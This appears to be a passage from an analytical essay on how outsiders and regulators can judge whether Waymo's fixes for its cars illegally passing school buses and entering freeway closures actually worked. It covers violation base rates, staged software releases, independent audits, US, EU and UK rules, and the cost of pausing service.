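About 33 weeks passed between the last publicly known violation in Austin, on March 25, and Waymo's statement, but school was in session for only about 21 of them. At the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in those 21 weeks. If the district's cameras and police worked as before, the absence of citations is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have improved there. By early 2026, though, the publicly known rate had already dropped to about one every ten weeks. At that rate, there is about a one in eight chance of seeing no violations in 21 weeks even if nothing more was fixed, so the remaining fault may still exist.

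A company can also reduce citations by keeping its cars away from school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service around schools, but the company could still have changed its routes or run fewer cars when school buses were running. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

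Critics can choose a misleading denominator too. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* compares violations per vehicle. One in four Waymo cars had illegally passed a bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo look 65 times worse. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, while most private cars are parked, so each robotaxi probably meets many more buses. The rough estimate per encounter for autumn 2025 put Waymo at two to seven times worse than Austin's drivers.

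Whether a fix worked depends on what counts as a failure. Engineers checking whether the planner still prioritizes clearing the way over waiting could reasonably exclude the Waymo that passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A parent asking whether the cars now stop for school buses would include it. Both counts are useful, but a company that reports only the engineers' count can truthfully call a fix successful while its cars still pass school buses.

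### What companies check before a release

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones before it decided on the June freeway recall, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA.

Before a release, engineers run regression tests and simulations. Waymo then sends the software to a few cars at a time, so that a mistake does not reach the whole fleet at once. The release that introduced the school-bus fault also spread gradually, but most cars had that release before the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

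The small first stage of a staged release can easily miss a rare fault. If the whole fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, 5 percent of the cars meet 150. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters has only a 14 percent chance of appearing in those cars that week. They would have to drive for 20 weeks to reach 3,000 encounters without a failure. Staged release works well for catching frequent failures, but to catch rare ones, a company would have to set the length of each stage by the number of relevant encounters.

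Waymo also tends to change several things at once. The November 2025 release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses. Bundling changes makes sense if the aim is to protect children as soon as possible, but then no one can tell from a fall in violations alone which change worked. Waymo could separate the effects by testing each change on its own in simulation.

Outsiders don't know what standard a fix has to meet. Waymo's filings on the school-bus fix and the June freeway fix include no test results, number of encounters or criteria for returning to service. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman warns readers to check the company's wording closely. He quotes a statement that Waymo had "invested" in exceeding human performance around school buses, and points out that this doesn't claim the company has done so. Waymo's safety chief, however, has claimed outright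 that it has.

### What outsiders ask for

Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company the next time it announces that it has fixed a fault. He wants companies to have criteria for suspending a service when their cars are breaking road rules, perhaps with outsiders involved in the decision. Road workers have an interest in those criteria because they are the most exposed. Infobae reports that unions and road workers' associations renewed their warnings after the November closures, because crews often avoid accidents by making eye contact with a driver.

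Koopman also suggests something like the points system for human licences. Repeated violations would force a company to stop driving or to avoid certain conditions. But a simple total would be unfair to large fleets. If 3,000 cars share one software driver, that driver could collect points much faster than one person, even if it drives better. The system would need to count points per encounter or per mile.

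In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the evidence that would show whether its school-bus fix worked. It requested the number of stopped buses, the software version each car was running at the time of each incident, and the measures and criteria the company used to judge safety. It also asked how Waymo decides to ground its fleet and what it does before returning a car to service. A company that does not answer fully can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

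Companies may have fair reasons to keep some of this information secret, since it could help competitors. An independent auditor could examine the logs privately and publish only the total numbers of encounters, sites, failures and software versions. The auditor should also know how many earlier fixes the company had tried. If a company tests ten inadequate fixes, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40 percent.

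A return to freeways in stages could use the same figures. Cars would first meet mock closures on a track, then real ones with a safety driver, then real ones without passengers, and finally real ones with riders. The company would decide in advance how many closures the cars must handle without a failure at each stage. In the second stage, it would have to replay each case where the safety driver took over and count a failure if the software would have entered the closed lane.

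### What the rules require

No US rule requires a company to show in advance that such a fix works. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology beforehand and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In a recall, the manufacturer must describe its remedy. When Waymo reported the flood fault in 2026 without a final remedy, NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one. The quarterly progress reports that follow a recall track how many vehicles have received the remedy. If a company can install software across its fleet in two weeks, that figure soon reaches 100 percent, even if the software doesn't work.

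NHTSA can investigate afterwards, but it opened its query into Waymo's school-bus remedy almost a year after the company finished installing it. Koopman lists several NTSB recommendations on automated vehicles since 2015 for which the board rated the federal response unacceptable. He proposes a federal safety standard with basic road-rule tests, including stopping for school buses. He concedes that passing these tests would not prove a car safe, but says the standard would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall.

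California has gone further by requiring Waymo to demonstrate a repair before it can use the freeways again, but the DMV has not said how many encounters or what stages the demonstration must include. Officials can adapt their demands to what Waymo finds, but Waymo cannot know in advance what will be enough. The public will not be able to check the decision unless the DMV publishes the evidence. Koopman called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before," according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

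European rules involve regulators earlier. In the European Union, an authority has to approve an automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer must return to the authority if an update affects the approved features. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It lets regulators suspend a system and makes it a crime to mislead them about safety. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Neither the EU nor Britain specifies how many times a vehicle must handle a situation correctly before a fault counts as fixed.

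### What waiting costs

Testing takes time, and people who favour fast deployment argue that delay also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* summarises the classic version of this argument, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that early deployment could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and that waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of their scenarios.

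Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be, but defenders can now cite real results. IIHS, for example, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo product director Vishay Nihalani said people should not "expect perfection" but that the cars also have to follow the rules, according to Good Morning America.

A pause of a few weeks on one type of road does much less harm than a delay of years. Waymo estimated that its whole fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. If freeways account for a tenth of that benefit, a 40-day pause on freeways would lead to half an additional serious-injury crash on average. In the 40 days before the suspension, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times. At that rate, the pause would prevent as much harm as it caused if each entry had a one in 22 chance of seriously injuring somebody. By this reckoning,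 the pause is clearly worthwhile if the chance is one in ten but does more harm than good if it is one in 200.

Nobody knows the real chance, and the assumed benefit may be too high. Freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, so there is less harm to prevent, and some riders will stay in a Waymo and take a slower route. Waymo bears much of the cost of the pause. Koopman told The New York Times that the company needs freeways to reach airports, which account for a large part of the business it hopes to win. That gives Waymo a reason to collect evidence quickly and to settle for too little of it.

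Waymo can find out sooner whether a fix worked without putting its driverless cars back among road crews. If 100 test cars with specialists behind the wheel each passed five closures a night, they would reach 3,000 passes in six nights. Covering several hundred different layouts would take longer, because many of the cars would pass the same closures.
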